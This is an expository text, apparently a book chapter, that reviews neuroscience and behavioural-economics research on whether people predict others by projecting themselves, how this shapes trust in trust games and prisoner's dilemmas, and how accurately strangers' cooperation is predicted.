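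Tamir and Mitchell (2010), in *Neural correlates of anchoring-and-adjustment during mentalizing*, looked for neural evidence of the adjustment that Epley and colleagues had inferred from people's answers. Participants rated their own preferences and another person's on the same scale. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex rose with the gap between the two ratings, as expected if larger adjustments take more work. *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* (2013) reports that people also took longer to answer when the gap was larger, but only when the other person was similar to them.

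These results fit simulation followed by adjustment, but they are hard to reconcile with the experiment on the liberal and the conservative, where ventral activity was lower when students' answers for the stranger differed from their own. If simulation can explain both more activity and less, neither result strictly tests it. The two findings may come from different parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, with the ventral part supplying the starting point and another part making the adjustment. The scanner's signal also tends to grow with the time a person spends on a question, so activity that rises with the gap might only reflect harder questions.

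### What else makes the region active

The argument from ventral activity to simulation runs backwards. Experiments show that the region is active when people think about themselves, and researchers then infer from its activity that people are using themselves as a model. The psychologist Russell Poldrack discussed this kind of argument in 2006 under the name "reverse inference", and expressed it with Bayes' rule:

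P(simulation | activity) = P(activity | simulation) × P(simulation) / P(activity)

As a made-up example, suppose you initially think there is a 50 percent chance that people are simulating, and the region is active 80 percent of the time when they are. If it is also active 60 percent of the time when they aren't, seeing it active raises the probability of simulation only to 57 percent (0.4 / 0.7). If it is active just 10 percent of the time when they aren't, the probability rises to 89 percent (0.4 / 0.45). The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often the region is active without simulation.

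Closeness to the person being judged seems to activate the medial prefrontal cortex. In *Clan Mentality*, Krienen, Tu and Buckner (2010) ran four experiments with 98 participants to separate closeness from similarity. Participants judged the preferences of similar and dissimilar friends and strangers. The region responded more to friends than to strangers, whether or not they were similar to the participant. If people used it to simulate those who think as they do, it should have responded most to similar people.

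People can also be close to their mothers without being similar to them. In *Neural representations of close others in collectivistic brains* (2012), Chinese adults showed comparable activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when judging their own traits and their mother's. Closeness can't fully explain Mitchell and colleagues' results, because both of their targets were strangers, although the students may have felt closer to the one they identified with.

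*On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* proposes that the ventral part registers value, and responds strongly when people think about themselves and their friends because those people matter to them. The experiment with the liberal and the conservative offers some support. In a second reaction-time test, Mitchell and colleagues measured how positively each student felt about the two strangers. Ventral activity correlated with these feelings at 0.58, slightly more than with measured similarity (0.54). The researchers replied that dorsal activity followed similarity closely (−0.72) and feelings only weakly (−0.28). That supports their reading of the dorsal part, but leaves open whether the ventral part was responding to similarity or to liking. They acknowledged that separating these effects remained a significant challenge.

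The medial prefrontal cortex also responds more when people consider their own physical features than when they consider someone else's, according to *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*. Judging a physical feature such as nose length doesn't require inferring anyone's mental state, so the region can be sensitive to whom people are thinking about even when they aren't simulating.

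### Choosing for someone else

Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, separated whose preferences a person is thinking about from whose choice she is making, which usually go together. Participants made some choices for themselves and others on behalf of a partner whose preferences they had learned. When they chose for themselves, one medial prefrontal area tracked how much they valued the options, and a neighbouring area tracked how much the partner would have valued them, although this was irrelevant to the choice. When they chose for the partner, the first area tracked the partner's values and the second tracked the participants' own.

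At least in this task, the division depended on which choice the participant was carrying out and which she was only keeping in mind, not on whether the choice was her own or another's, or whether the other person was similar to her. This is a problem for anyone who treats one area as the place where people consult themselves, but not for simulation, because Nicolle and colleagues found that participants modelled the partner's choices using the same computations as their own, in a neighbouring area. This resembles Heal's case of the two decision-making mechanisms, which she would count as simulation.

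The model a person uses to predict others may also change with use. In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, people's own preferences shifted after they learned someone else's. The researchers used the same repetition method as Jenkins and colleagues to measure how much the brain's representations of the two sets of values overlapped. Changes in that overlap predicted how far a person's preferences moved. If Lisa spends long enough predicting Frank's gambles, she may come to like gambling a little more.

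### A test with colours

The studies described so far mostly tested whether people use themselves as a guide when judging others, which they can do without simulating, as with the false consensus effect. Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015), in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, tried to separate simulation from simpler forms of projection. They asked 24 students in Salzburg to choose which of two colours they preferred, and to predict the choices of a typical student of the same sex and a typical retiree of the opposite sex.

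Sometimes the two colours were clearly different, such as green and blue, and participants could use a rule about what retirees like. At other times, both were shades of the same colour. Few people have a theory about which of two greens a retiree prefers, so Schurz and colleagues expected participants to simulate by looking at the colours and noticing their own reaction. If the midline areas, including the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, were used for simulation, they should have been especially active when participants judged shades of one colour for another student.

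Those areas did respond more to the student than to the retiree, but the type of colour pair made no difference. Other areas, on the right side of the frontal lobe and in the upper parietal lobe, showed a pattern more like what you would expect if people were using a theory. Schurz and colleagues concluded that people use both strategies at once.

The students' choices showed projection too. The odds that a student predicted her own favourite colour for someone else were only about a fifth as high for the retiree as for the other student. Students also took longer to predict the retiree's choices. However, their predictions were about "typical" people and weren't checked against what students or retirees actually prefer. Participants may have been simulating whenever they looked at the colours, even when they could have used a rule, which would explain why the type of pair made no difference.

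### Patterns of activity

More recent studies compare the pattern of activity across many small parts of a region, not just its average activity, since two tasks can produce the same average with very different patterns. *An attachment theoretical perspective for the neural representation of close others* describes a 2018 study by Mark Thornton and colleagues, which found that people's own mental states produced more distinct patterns than those of other people, whether close or not. This is roughly what one would expect if people know their own states in detail and others' only in outline.

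In 2020 Andrea Courtney and Meghan Meyer found that the closer people felt to someone, the more their pattern of activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when thinking about that person resembled the pattern when thinking about themselves. But Robert Chavez, Taylor Guthrie and Jack Kapustka found nearly the opposite for similarity. They recruited 108 people from 20 real groups, such as student clubs and teams of coworkers (Dolan, 2025, *Neuroscientists uncover a fascinating fact about social thinking in the brain*). The members of each group rated themselves and one another on traits related to warmth and competence, then judged in the scanner whether words such as "happy" or "clumsy" described each person.

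The more similar participants considered someone to themselves, the less similar the activity patterns were in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex. Patterns in the ventral part instead followed how similar the group members were to one another. Chavez reasonably suggests that the dorsal result reflects a need to distinguish oneself from others, but the experiment didn't test this.

This result doesn't directly contradict Mitchell and colleagues, who measured average activity and asked about strangers. Participants who know someone well can also remember whether that person is clumsy without simulating or projecting anything. Still, if people simply used the same brain activity to think about similar others as to think about themselves, Chavez and colleagues should have found the opposite result in the dorsal part.

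### Mindreading without the region

If medial prefrontal activity reliably indicated mindreading, it should appear whenever people read minds. Otti, Wohlschlaeger and Noll-Hussong (2015), in *Is the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Necessary for Theory of Mind?*, scanned 20 healthy people while they watched a well-known set of animations in which triangles move as if they had intentions, and detected no activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. A scan can miss weak activity, especially in a small group, so the participants may still have been using the region.

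Studies of patients with brain damage are a more direct test of whether people rely on the medial prefrontal cortex to understand others, and Mitchell and colleagues cite such studies as evidence that they do. But in 2004 Chris Bird and colleagues described a patient with extensive damage to this region from a stroke who still did well on tests of mindreading. This case suggests that people can solve at least some of these tests without the region, even if they normally use it.

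### Playing against people and machines

*Attachment, Mentalizing and Trauma* notes that medial prefrontal activity can depend on whether people believe they are dealing with another person, even if the partner behaves in the same way. Helen Gallagher and colleagues (2002) scanned volunteers while they played stone, paper, scissors. The volunteers believed they were playing against the experimenter in some rounds and a computer in others, but they faced a random sequence of moves in both. The medial prefrontal cortex was more active when they thought they were playing against the experimenter.

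Sören Krach and colleagues (2008) had twenty people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against four opponents, which they believed were a computer, a robot that looked like a machine, a robot with humanlike features, and a person. Activity in the medial frontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, an area near the ear, increased steadily from the computer to the person. Every opponent's moves were random, so thinking about what an opponent wanted couldn't have helped players predict them. The activity depended on what players believed about the opponent, and a humanlike appearance was enough to raise it above the level for the machinelike robot.

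This matters for prediction because a humanlike appearance doesn't show that a machine decides as people do. *Robots As Intentional Agents*, a review of how neuroscience could help make robots appear more social, adopts the simulation account of mindreading. If that account is right, people might simulate a more humanlike robot more, but no more correctly. But Krach's scans don't establish that the players were simulating. The players also reported more fun and more competition with the more humanlike opponents, which might account for some of the difference in brain activity.

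It is equally unclear what the lower brain activity during play against a computer means. The players might have attributed less of a mind to the computer, or they might have attributed one by a different process. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* raises the same question about people who elicit a weaker response, but does not answer it.

*Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans* compares a mathematical model of how someone anticipates an opponent in a simple two-player game with brain scans of people playing it. Different parts of the model matched activity in different areas. A result like this can fit more than one model, but it can also count against a specific account of how people predict each other, which the location of activity alone rarely does.

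## How much trust rests on expecting others to act as oneself would

Researchers can also study trust without a scanner, by asking players what they expect of one another and recording how much money they risk. If the sender in the trust game predicts the receiver by imagining herself in his place, her trust depends on her own honesty, so she will hand over her money if she would share it as the receiver, but not if she would keep everything.

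Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, inferred from earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that cooperative players think some people cooperate and others compete, while competitive players think everyone competes. In 1977, Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee reported that people who cooperated in a similar dilemma expected more cooperation from others than defectors did.

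Experience in the game, rather than projection, could explain why only the competitive players thought everyone was like them. Someone who defects in every round of a repeated game will soon provoke even a well-meaning partner into defecting. The defector will then see little except defection and may conclude that people are like that, whereas cooperators will meet both kinds of player. Earlier tests had also left some doubt about whether there are two stable types of people with these two views of others, according to Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*.

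### Honest people expect honesty

Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2012), in *Trust, Values and False Consensus*, measured people's trustworthiness and their expectations of others separately. They had 124 students in Rome play up to twelve rounds of the trust game, with a new anonymous partner each time. The sender had 10.50 euros and could send up to 10, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. Before learning what the sender had sent, each receiver said how much he would return for every amount he might get. The average share he would return was the measure of his trustworthiness. In every round, all the players also estimated what share other receivers would return, and earned more the closer they came.

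| Rounds | Extra share expected from others, for each extra 10 points the player would return | Variation in expectations that the player's own trustworthiness accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 7.4 points | 59% |
| 4–6 | 5.4 points | 31% |
| 7–9 | 4.8 points | 26% |
| 10–12 | 4.5 points | 25% |

The link between players' own trustworthiness and what they expected of others weakened with experience, but it was still there after nine rounds. This may be partly because players saw only the outcome of their own pair, so a sender who sent nothing learned nothing about receivers. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the link. When Butler and colleagues offered some players in a related experiment four times as much for correct estimates, the correlation went up.

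The table doesn't show whether belief or conduct came first. A student may keep the money because he believes everyone else does and that only a fool would return it. To look for an earlier source of trustworthiness, Butler and colleagues asked the students how much their parents had stressed good citizenship and loyalty to groups. Students whose parents had stressed these more were somewhat more trustworthy and expected more of others. But upbringing accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in trustworthiness and 2.5 percent of the variation in early expectations, and by the last rounds its link with expectations was no longer statistically significant. Parents who teach loyalty may also teach their children directly that people can be trusted. *Trust, Values, and False Consensus* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2015), the journal version of the study, claims only that the results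 are consistent with people extrapolating from themselves.

### The cost of trusting too much or too little

A second experiment measured how much money people lost through mistaken expectations. Another 122 students played a single round online, in which larger transfers were multiplied by smaller amounts. One euro became about 8, four became about 16, and nine became about 24. Sending any money cost 0.50 euros.

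Suppose receivers actually return half of what they get. A sender who expects this does best by sending 4 euros, and she ends up with 14 on average (10.50 − 0.50 − 4 + 8). A sender who expects only a quarter back will send 1 euro, and one who expects three quarters back will send 9. Both end up with 13 on average, because the first sends too little and the second sends too much.

The students' results followed the same pattern. Butler and colleagues matched each student's decision as sender with a randomly chosen student's decision as receiver. Senders whose expectations were within 10 points of the truth earned about 11.80 euros. Those who expected too little earned 9.90 and those who expected too much earned 10.20, in both cases less than if they had sent nothing.

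Butler and colleagues attribute this loss of nearly a fifth to false consensus, but their figures support a weaker claim. The correlation between a student's trustworthiness and the error in her expectations was 0.39, so trustworthiness accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in errors. Errors from other sources would also have cost senders money.

Mistaken trust may also cost people money outside the laboratory. In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009) used a survey of more than 100,000 people in 32 mostly European countries, who rated from 0 to 10 how far most people can be trusted. After allowing for education, age and other differences, household income was highest among those who answered 7. It was about 14 percent lower among people at the bottom of the scale, a gap as large as the one associated with a college degree, and 7.3 percent lower among those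 who answered 10. In Sweden, where trust is high, income peaked at 9. More trusting people were also more likely to have been cheated by banks, food sellers, repairmen and sellers of second-hand goods.

Income may rise with trust because people who are doing well trust more, but it is hard to see how that would make income fall again at the highest levels of trust. The survey can't show whether the people who trusted too much were projecting their own honesty or were optimistic for some other reason.

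### Krueger's claim that projection produces cooperation

Many people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even when they play it once with a stranger. Joachim Krueger, who had earlier shown with Clement that people overproject, thinks projection is the reason. Krueger and Acevedo (2003) proposed this briefly in *Why cooperate*, and Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone (2012) developed it into a full theory in *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas*. They argue that people cooperate to the extent that they believe others respond to the situation as they do.

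Consider the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first section's calculation, *p* was the chance that the other player cooperates, and it stayed the same whatever she did. Now let *p* be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as she does. If she cooperates, she expects the other to cooperate with probability *p*, so she can expect

3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*

If she defects, she expects the other to defect with probability *p* and to cooperate otherwise, so she can expect

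1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating looks better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* is above 5/7 (about 0.71). At *p* = 0.8, for example, she expects 2.4 points from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting.

Dawes's sample of one isn't quite enough to make her cooperate. If her own choice is all she has to go on, she should put the chance that the other player's choice matches hers at 2/3, and she would then expect 2 points from cooperating and 2.33 from defecting. If mutual cooperation were worth 4 points instead of 3, the threshold would drop to 5/8 and she would cooperate. So the theory predicts more cooperation when mutual cooperation is worth more, and *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* counts this successful prediction in the theory's favour.

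Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) found this in four prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. The share of players who cooperated rose from 23 to 60 percent as that payoff increased. But other theories predict the same result. The player in the first section who felt bad about cheating isn't projecting, yet she would cooperate if she thought the other's chance of cooperating was above one half. With 4 points for mutual cooperation, that threshold would fall to one third.

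In *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, players who projected their own attitudes onto others were more likely to cooperate. Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone also devised a version of the game in which a player who has chosen to cooperate gets a last-minute chance to switch unilaterally to defection. If she cooperated because she took her choice as a sign of what the other player would do, she already expects the other player to cooperate, so switching should tempt her. It shouldn't if she cooperated out of decency. They report that three studies, which they call illustrative, support projection and none of its rivals.

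### Can her choice be evidence if it has no effect?

The obvious objection is that her choice doesn't cause the other player's, because he decides without knowing what she has done. Whatever he has chosen, she gets more by defecting, and the calculation that favours cooperation seems to treat her decision as if it could change his.

Krueger and his co-authors reply that the objection rests on confusing two correlations. Across many pairs of strangers, the two players' choices are uncorrelated because they act independently. But there is a correlation within the mind of a single player who is still deciding, because she expects more cooperation when she considers cooperating than when she considers defecting. This makes sense even if she has no influence over the other player. Two people facing the same situation may choose alike for the same reasons, just as two thermometers in a room show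 similar temperatures although neither affects the other.

The comparison also shows why the reply is flawed as advice. If you warm one thermometer in your hand, you can no longer use its reading to predict the other's. Similarly, a player who cooperates to make the other's cooperation look likely has interfered with her own evidence. The 2012 paper concedes that this kind of reasoning is magical thinking in some other cases, though not in social dilemmas. Still, Krueger's theory could be right about why people cooperate, even if they would earn more by defecting.

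The theory explains less in the trust game. Once the receiver has his 30 dollars, he knows that the sender trusted him, so he has nothing left to predict and projection gives him no reason to return any of it. The sender can still project, but according to Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Trust*, she first has to work out what she would do as the receiver and then assume that he would do the same. Both steps are uncertain, so the researchers expect the link between her prediction and what he does to be positive but small.

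### Other reasons to trust

The students in Rome seem to have had reasons for trusting besides profit. On average they expected receivers to return 27 percent, less than the third a sender needs to break even, yet senders sent something about two thirds of the time. Some senders no doubt expected more than the average, but probably not all did.

In 2014 David Dunning, Detlef Fetchenhauer and colleagues argued that people trust strangers less because they expect a reward than because they feel they owe strangers a certain respect. On their view, keeping the money would imply that the receiver looks like a cheat. Krueger and colleagues doubt that there is any general norm of trusting. If there were, they argue, people would punish those who failed to trust, and a 2011 study by Cristina Bicchieri and colleagues indicates that people don't. Krueger and colleagues leave open whether a weaker sense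 of obligation makes people trust more than they otherwise would.

Fear of betrayal can reduce trust. In 2004 Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser reported that people want better odds to depend on another person than to take a similar gamble decided by chance. When receivers return either half or nothing, a sender who cares only about money needs a chance of repayment above two thirds. A sender who dislikes betrayal enough may require three quarters, and would then keep her money at a 70 percent chance even though she expects to gain by sending it. A 2008 study reported evidence of this aversion in six countries, including Brazil, Oman and the United States, but in 2020 Fetchenhauer and colleagues questioned whether it guides trust in strangers.

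Experience can change a person's trust in either direction. *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) finds that changes in players' beliefs with experience are central to their behavior in long games. Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, accept that projection can start cooperation but doubt that it can sustain it, because people who meet repeatedly will notice how much they differ. People who trust also learn more from experience because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, a suspicious person who never takes the risk never finds out that she was wrong.

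Krueger now treats projection as only one of ten rules of thumb for trusting. *Heuristic Trust* lists it alongside copying what other people do, protecting one's reputation and trusting blindly. Krueger and colleagues also say that senders pay too much attention to their own possible gains and neglect what the receiver would gain by keeping the money. Such senders may never imagine themselves in the receiver's place.

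### Whether belief or conduct comes first

Krueger's theory holds only if people form an expectation from their own inclinations and then act on it. They could instead decide first and then adopt a belief that suits the decision. Someone who has just defected may find it comforting to think the other player would have done the same.

Experiments that change people's circumstances give some support to each view. Toma and Woltin describe studies in which people attributed more of their own traits to a partner when they expected to cooperate with him than when they expected to compete. In later studies, people did this only when they thought the joint task would probably succeed, and only when they were told the success would be due to them. Expecting to cooperate seems to have caused the projection. But these studies concern personality traits, and a player who thinks her partner is as clever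 as she is may not think he is as honest.

The experiment by Charness and colleagues included people who didn't play and only guessed what others had chosen. They too expected more cooperation when it paid more. They had no choice of their own to justify, so rationalisation can't fully explain this expectation. They may still have guessed by asking what they would have done.

Neither experiment changed people's expectations while holding everything else constant. Krueger and Clement came closer in their sandwich-board study, where raising students' estimates of how many others would agree to wear the sign didn't reliably make them more willing to wear it. That result doesn't carry over easily to trust, because a student who wears a sign loses nothing if everyone else refuses, while a sender who is wrong about the receiver loses her money.

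No one yet knows what share of trust is due to projection. The 59 percent in the Rome experiment is a share of the differences in what students expected when they knew almost nothing about the other players, and it would include any students who fitted their own conduct to what they expected of others. It also leaves out other influences on what a sender does once she has her forecast, such as a reluctance to insult the receiver or a fear of being cheated.

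## How accurately people predict a stranger's cooperation

A person can be right about most strangers without knowing anything about them. If 60 percent of players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, someone who guesses "cooperate" every time will be right 60 percent of the time. Someone who guesses "cooperate" at random, 60 percent of the time, will do worse. She is right only when she happens to say "cooperate" about a cooperator or "defect" about a defector, which has a probability of

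0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The number of correct guesses means little unless we also know how many players cooperated and how often the guessers said "cooperate". Researchers can use those two figures to work out the score of someone who said "cooperate" equally often but at random. People who beat that score must have noticed something that separates cooperators from defectors. It is usually harder to beat someone who always gives the more common answer, which requires knowing what most people do but not telling strangers apart. When most players cooperate, a guesser can do better only by spotting defectors without wrongly suspecting too many cooperators.

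### Half an hour of conversation

In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published the best-known experiment of this kind. Ninety-nine students talked for thirty minutes in groups of three strangers, knowing that each would then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two for a few dollars. They could promise to cooperate, but nothing forced them to keep the promise, so anyone who planned to defect had a good reason to seem trustworthy. Each student then chose privately and predicted both partners' choices.

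| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Student predicted cooperation** | 130 | 31 |
| **Student predicted defection** | 16 | 21 |

The students were right 151 times out of 198, or 76 percent. A random guesser who said "cooperate" as often as they did would have been right 65 percent of the time, so the students could evidently tell cooperators from defectors to some extent. Of the partners they expected to defect, 57 percent did, compared with 26 percent of partners overall. But always guessing "cooperate" would have given 146 correct predictions, only five fewer.

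Promises affect how often players cooperate. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), the same three researchers found that about a quarter of students who weren't majoring in economics defected when players could make promises. Nearly half defected when players couldn't, although some of this second group also had less time to talk. Occasionally a player announces that he will defect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, note that partners correctly predicted defection in every known case. Researchers leave these cases out because including them would make people look more perceptive than they are.

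Sparks and colleagues combined the 1993 experiment with two later ones by other teams and three of their own. In all six, students talked in groups of two to four for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. The researchers measured accuracy with the odds ratio, which can be calculated for the table above as an example. When a partner went on to cooperate, students had predicted cooperation 130 times and defection 16 times, or odds of about 8 to 1. When a partner went on to defect, the odds were 31 to 21, or about 1.5 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the predictions were unrelated to what partners did.

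Across the six experiments the ratio was 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. People did better than chance, but by much less than the 1993 table suggests. The results varied widely, with ratios of 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00 in the three new experiments. The experiment with the ratio of 0.90, where students did no better than chance, had the largest groups, and Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that people learn less about each person in a bigger group. Knowing one another beforehand didn't reliably help. In one experiment, the few students who already knew their partners predicted them perfectly. In another, acquaintances were right 70 percent of the time, below the 74.5 percent expected by chance.

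### When the game comes as a surprise

In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them about a game. They wanted to recreate an ordinary first meeting, where people don't usually know that one of them will soon have a chance to cheat the other. Each student could keep three dollars or transfer them to a partner, who would receive double, and then guessed what each partner had done.

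The students got 109 of 206 guesses right, when chance would have given 108. Always guessing "cooperate" would have given 136 correct guesses, because that many of the choices were cooperative.

The students' own choices probably explain much of this failure. In 87 percent of cases, a student guessed that her partner had done the same as she had. A person's own choice may be good evidence about the average person, as Dawes argued, but it can't help her tell which of two strangers will defect. If 66 percent of people cooperate and everyone expects a partner to match them, their guesses will be right 55 percent of the time (0.66² + 0.34²), close to the students' 53 percent. The students chose before they guessed, so some may also have guessed whatever made their own choice look better.

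Cooperation followed some patterns, but the guessers mostly missed them. Students from wealthier neighbourhoods cooperated more, and students of both sexes cooperated more with good-looking partners. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative traits tended to defect against people who had often interrupted them. In one analysis that controlled for the guessers' own choices, the guessers expected more cooperation from the more manipulative partners, perhaps because such people can be charming.

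In an earlier experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues (2012), strangers who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, and touched their hands or face during a conversation were less generous in a surprise game afterwards. Manson and colleagues coded the same four behaviours in their own videos and found no link with defection.

It makes sense that predictions would be better when players know about the game beforehand, because they can discuss it and judge whether a promise sounds sincere. When the game is a surprise, nobody has made a promise about it or decided how to play. But the experiments also differ in how long people talked and how many were in each group. In DeSteno's experiment, strangers who talked face to face predicted one another better than those who chatted online, although none of them knew about the game. So comparing the experiments doesn't isolate the effect of announcing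 the game.

Frank argued in 1988 that evolution should have made people better at scrutinising one another the more they stood to lose from cheats. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* applies the same reasoning to cheats, who should become better at deceiving the more they stand to gain. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector who fools a cooperative player gains 4 points, because he gets 5 instead of 1. A cooperative player who recognises a defector, and so defects herself, gains only 1 point, because she gets 1 instead of 0.

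### A minute of video

Vogt, Efferson and Fehr (2013), in *Can we see inside?*, recorded sixty-second videos of people who then played either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, so the safe choice is to hunt hare. A player who means to cooperate in a stag hunt wants his partner to know it, whereas a defector in a prisoner's dilemma wants to hide his intentions. Evolutionary theory therefore predicts that people's appearance should reveal their choices in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

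Instead, raters who watched the videos did no better than chance on the stag hunt, with or without sound, but somewhat better on the prisoner's dilemma. The raters expected attractive people to hunt stag and women to cooperate more than men. Vogt and colleagues then used two models to test whether this accuracy could have helped cooperation evolve, and concluded that it was probably too low.

Even this small success may not come from reading individuals. Ninety-four students at Chapman University played a game in which each chose to split ten dollars or to try to take it all, and 422 people online later guessed their choices. Some raters saw only an identification number, some a label giving the player's gender, some a photograph, and some a silent video of two or three seconds. Women cooperated more often than men (86 percent against 61), so it helped to know a player's gender. But raters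 who saw photographs or videos guessed first-round choices no better than those who saw only the gender label. In 2022 Bastian Jaeger and colleagues reported that students who saw only photographs of strangers' faces couldn't tell who was trustworthy, even when they earned money for being right.

### Game shows with large stakes

Laboratory games usually involve a few dollars, which may make it easy to be generous. The British television show *Golden Balls* offered larger sums. Two finalists talked and then secretly chose to split the jackpot or steal it. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) analysed these finals, in which the average jackpot was more than 20,000 dollars, and found that about 53 percent of players chose to split.

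Some predictors of the players' choices would surprise a viewer. Young men split less often than young women, but among older players the difference reversed. Players were less likely to split with someone who had earlier tried to vote them off the show. They were not noticeably more likely to split when they had reason to expect their opponent to split, which doesn't fit well with theories that people predict the other person's choice before making their own. In later work on the show, van den Assem, van Dolder and Uyanga Turmunkh found that players who hedged or only implied a promise cooperated less often than those who promised plainly, perhaps because players preferred not to tell an outright lie.

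Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2012) studied a similar Dutch show, in which players who volunteered a promise to share were about 50 percentage points more likely to share than other players. They then asked people in a laboratory to watch the show and state how likely each player was to share. The viewers correctly gave higher probabilities to women and to players who volunteered a promise. They could also tell, to some extent, whether a player was lying when the host asked what he intended to do. Yet on average, they rated players who shared only 7 percentage points more likely to share than players who didn't.

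Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy had people watch the *Golden Balls* finalists talk and then predict their choices. The viewers had limited success, and algorithms did significantly better with the same conversations. This suggests that the viewers missed information in the conversations, though an algorithm trained on many episodes can also draw on how earlier players behaved. Viewers made more use of the algorithm's warnings when they received them before the video than after it.

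### Expecting too little of strangers

People can also underestimate how trustworthy strangers are in general. Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of people who had played the receiver in a trust game. The participants decided whether to trust each one and estimated that roughly half would return the money, but about four in five had chosen to. Paying participants for accurate estimates didn't remove the error.

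Fetchenhauer and Dunning blame people's cynicism on one-sided experience, since people find out when they have trusted a cheat but not when they have turned down an honest person. To test this, they told some participants what every receiver had done, told others only about the receivers they had trusted, and told a third group nothing. Those who learned about every receiver became less cynical than the other two groups.

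Partial feedback might not help. Suppose a woman meets twenty strangers, sixteen of whom are honest. She trusts ten, and eight of them repay her. If she treated these ten as a fair sample, she would correctly conclude that 80 percent of the strangers are honest. But she may think the eight repaid her because she chose well, and assume that the ten she turned down would all have cheated. She will then believe that only eight of the twenty, or 40 percent, are honest, and nothing she has seen will contradict this.

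People aren't always too cynical, however. In the 1993 experiment, students expected 81 percent of their partners to cooperate and 74 percent did, and Sparks and colleagues also found that people predicted too much cooperation. Manson's students predicted about the right amount, but people who only watched videos of their conversations predicted too little. So people seem to be most cynical about strangers they haven't spoken to, perhaps because talking makes them warm to each other or makes it harder to suspect someone who has just been friendly. The video raters also differed from the students in that the players couldn't help or cheat them.

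### The person and the base rate

The table compares how four groups of guessers did with how the two imaginary guessers would have done on the same games.

| Who guessed | Correct guesses | Random guesser | Always "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who talked for 30 minutes, expecting a game | 76% | 65% | 74% |
| Students who talked for 10 minutes, not expecting a game | 53% | 52% | 66% |
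| Viewers of those 10-minute conversations, not expecting a game | 56% | 51% | 66% |
| Online raters of the Chapman students, first round | 56% | 54% | 74% |

Only the students in the first row did better than they would have by predicting "cooperate" every time. The others would have gained between 10 and 18 points from knowing that most players cooperate, much more than they gained by judging individuals.

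The online raters expected 54 percent of the Chapman students to split the money. That was almost exactly the share who split on television, but 20 points too low for these players. The base rate changes with the game, the stakes, the players and whether they can make promises, so a person needs a record of how people behave in that situation, and imagining her own choice adds only one case to it.

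Knowing how a person acted before also improves predictions. In the Chapman game, raters guessed again after learning what each player and partner had done in the first round. Their guesses became more accurate in every condition, including the one where they saw only a number.

An impression formed in conversation improves predictions only slightly, but it can still change a decision. If 60 percent of players cooperate and a woman predicts cooperation for 70 percent of those who do, the odds ratio of 2.19 that Sparks and colleagues found implies that she will also predict it for about 52 percent of defectors. She will be right 61 percent of the time, one percentage point more often than if she always guessed "cooperate". The people she expects to cooperate will do so 67 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those she expects to defect.

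The player in the first section who would feel bad about cheating a cooperator cooperates when she thinks the other person is more likely than not to cooperate. If she had no impression of the other players, she would put that chance at 60 percent and cooperate with everyone. Once she has formed impressions, she would defect against the people she distrusts, because their chance of cooperating drops to 48 percent, even though nearly half of them would have cooperated with her.

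## How many steps ahead people credit an opponent with thinking

The people someone distrusts are also forming impressions of her. If a partner cooperates only with those he expects to cooperate, she has to predict what he expects of her to predict his choice, and that may depend on what he thinks she expects of him. Economists study this kind of nested prediction with a game in which honesty doesn't matter.

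Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a prize. Players who don't think about the others might pick any number, so a group of them would average about 50. A player who expects this should guess two thirds of 50, or 33.3. If she expects the others to have worked that out, she should guess 22.2, and one step further gives 14.8. (These figures ignore the effect of her own guess on the average. In a group of eight, the best answer to random opponents is 31.8.)

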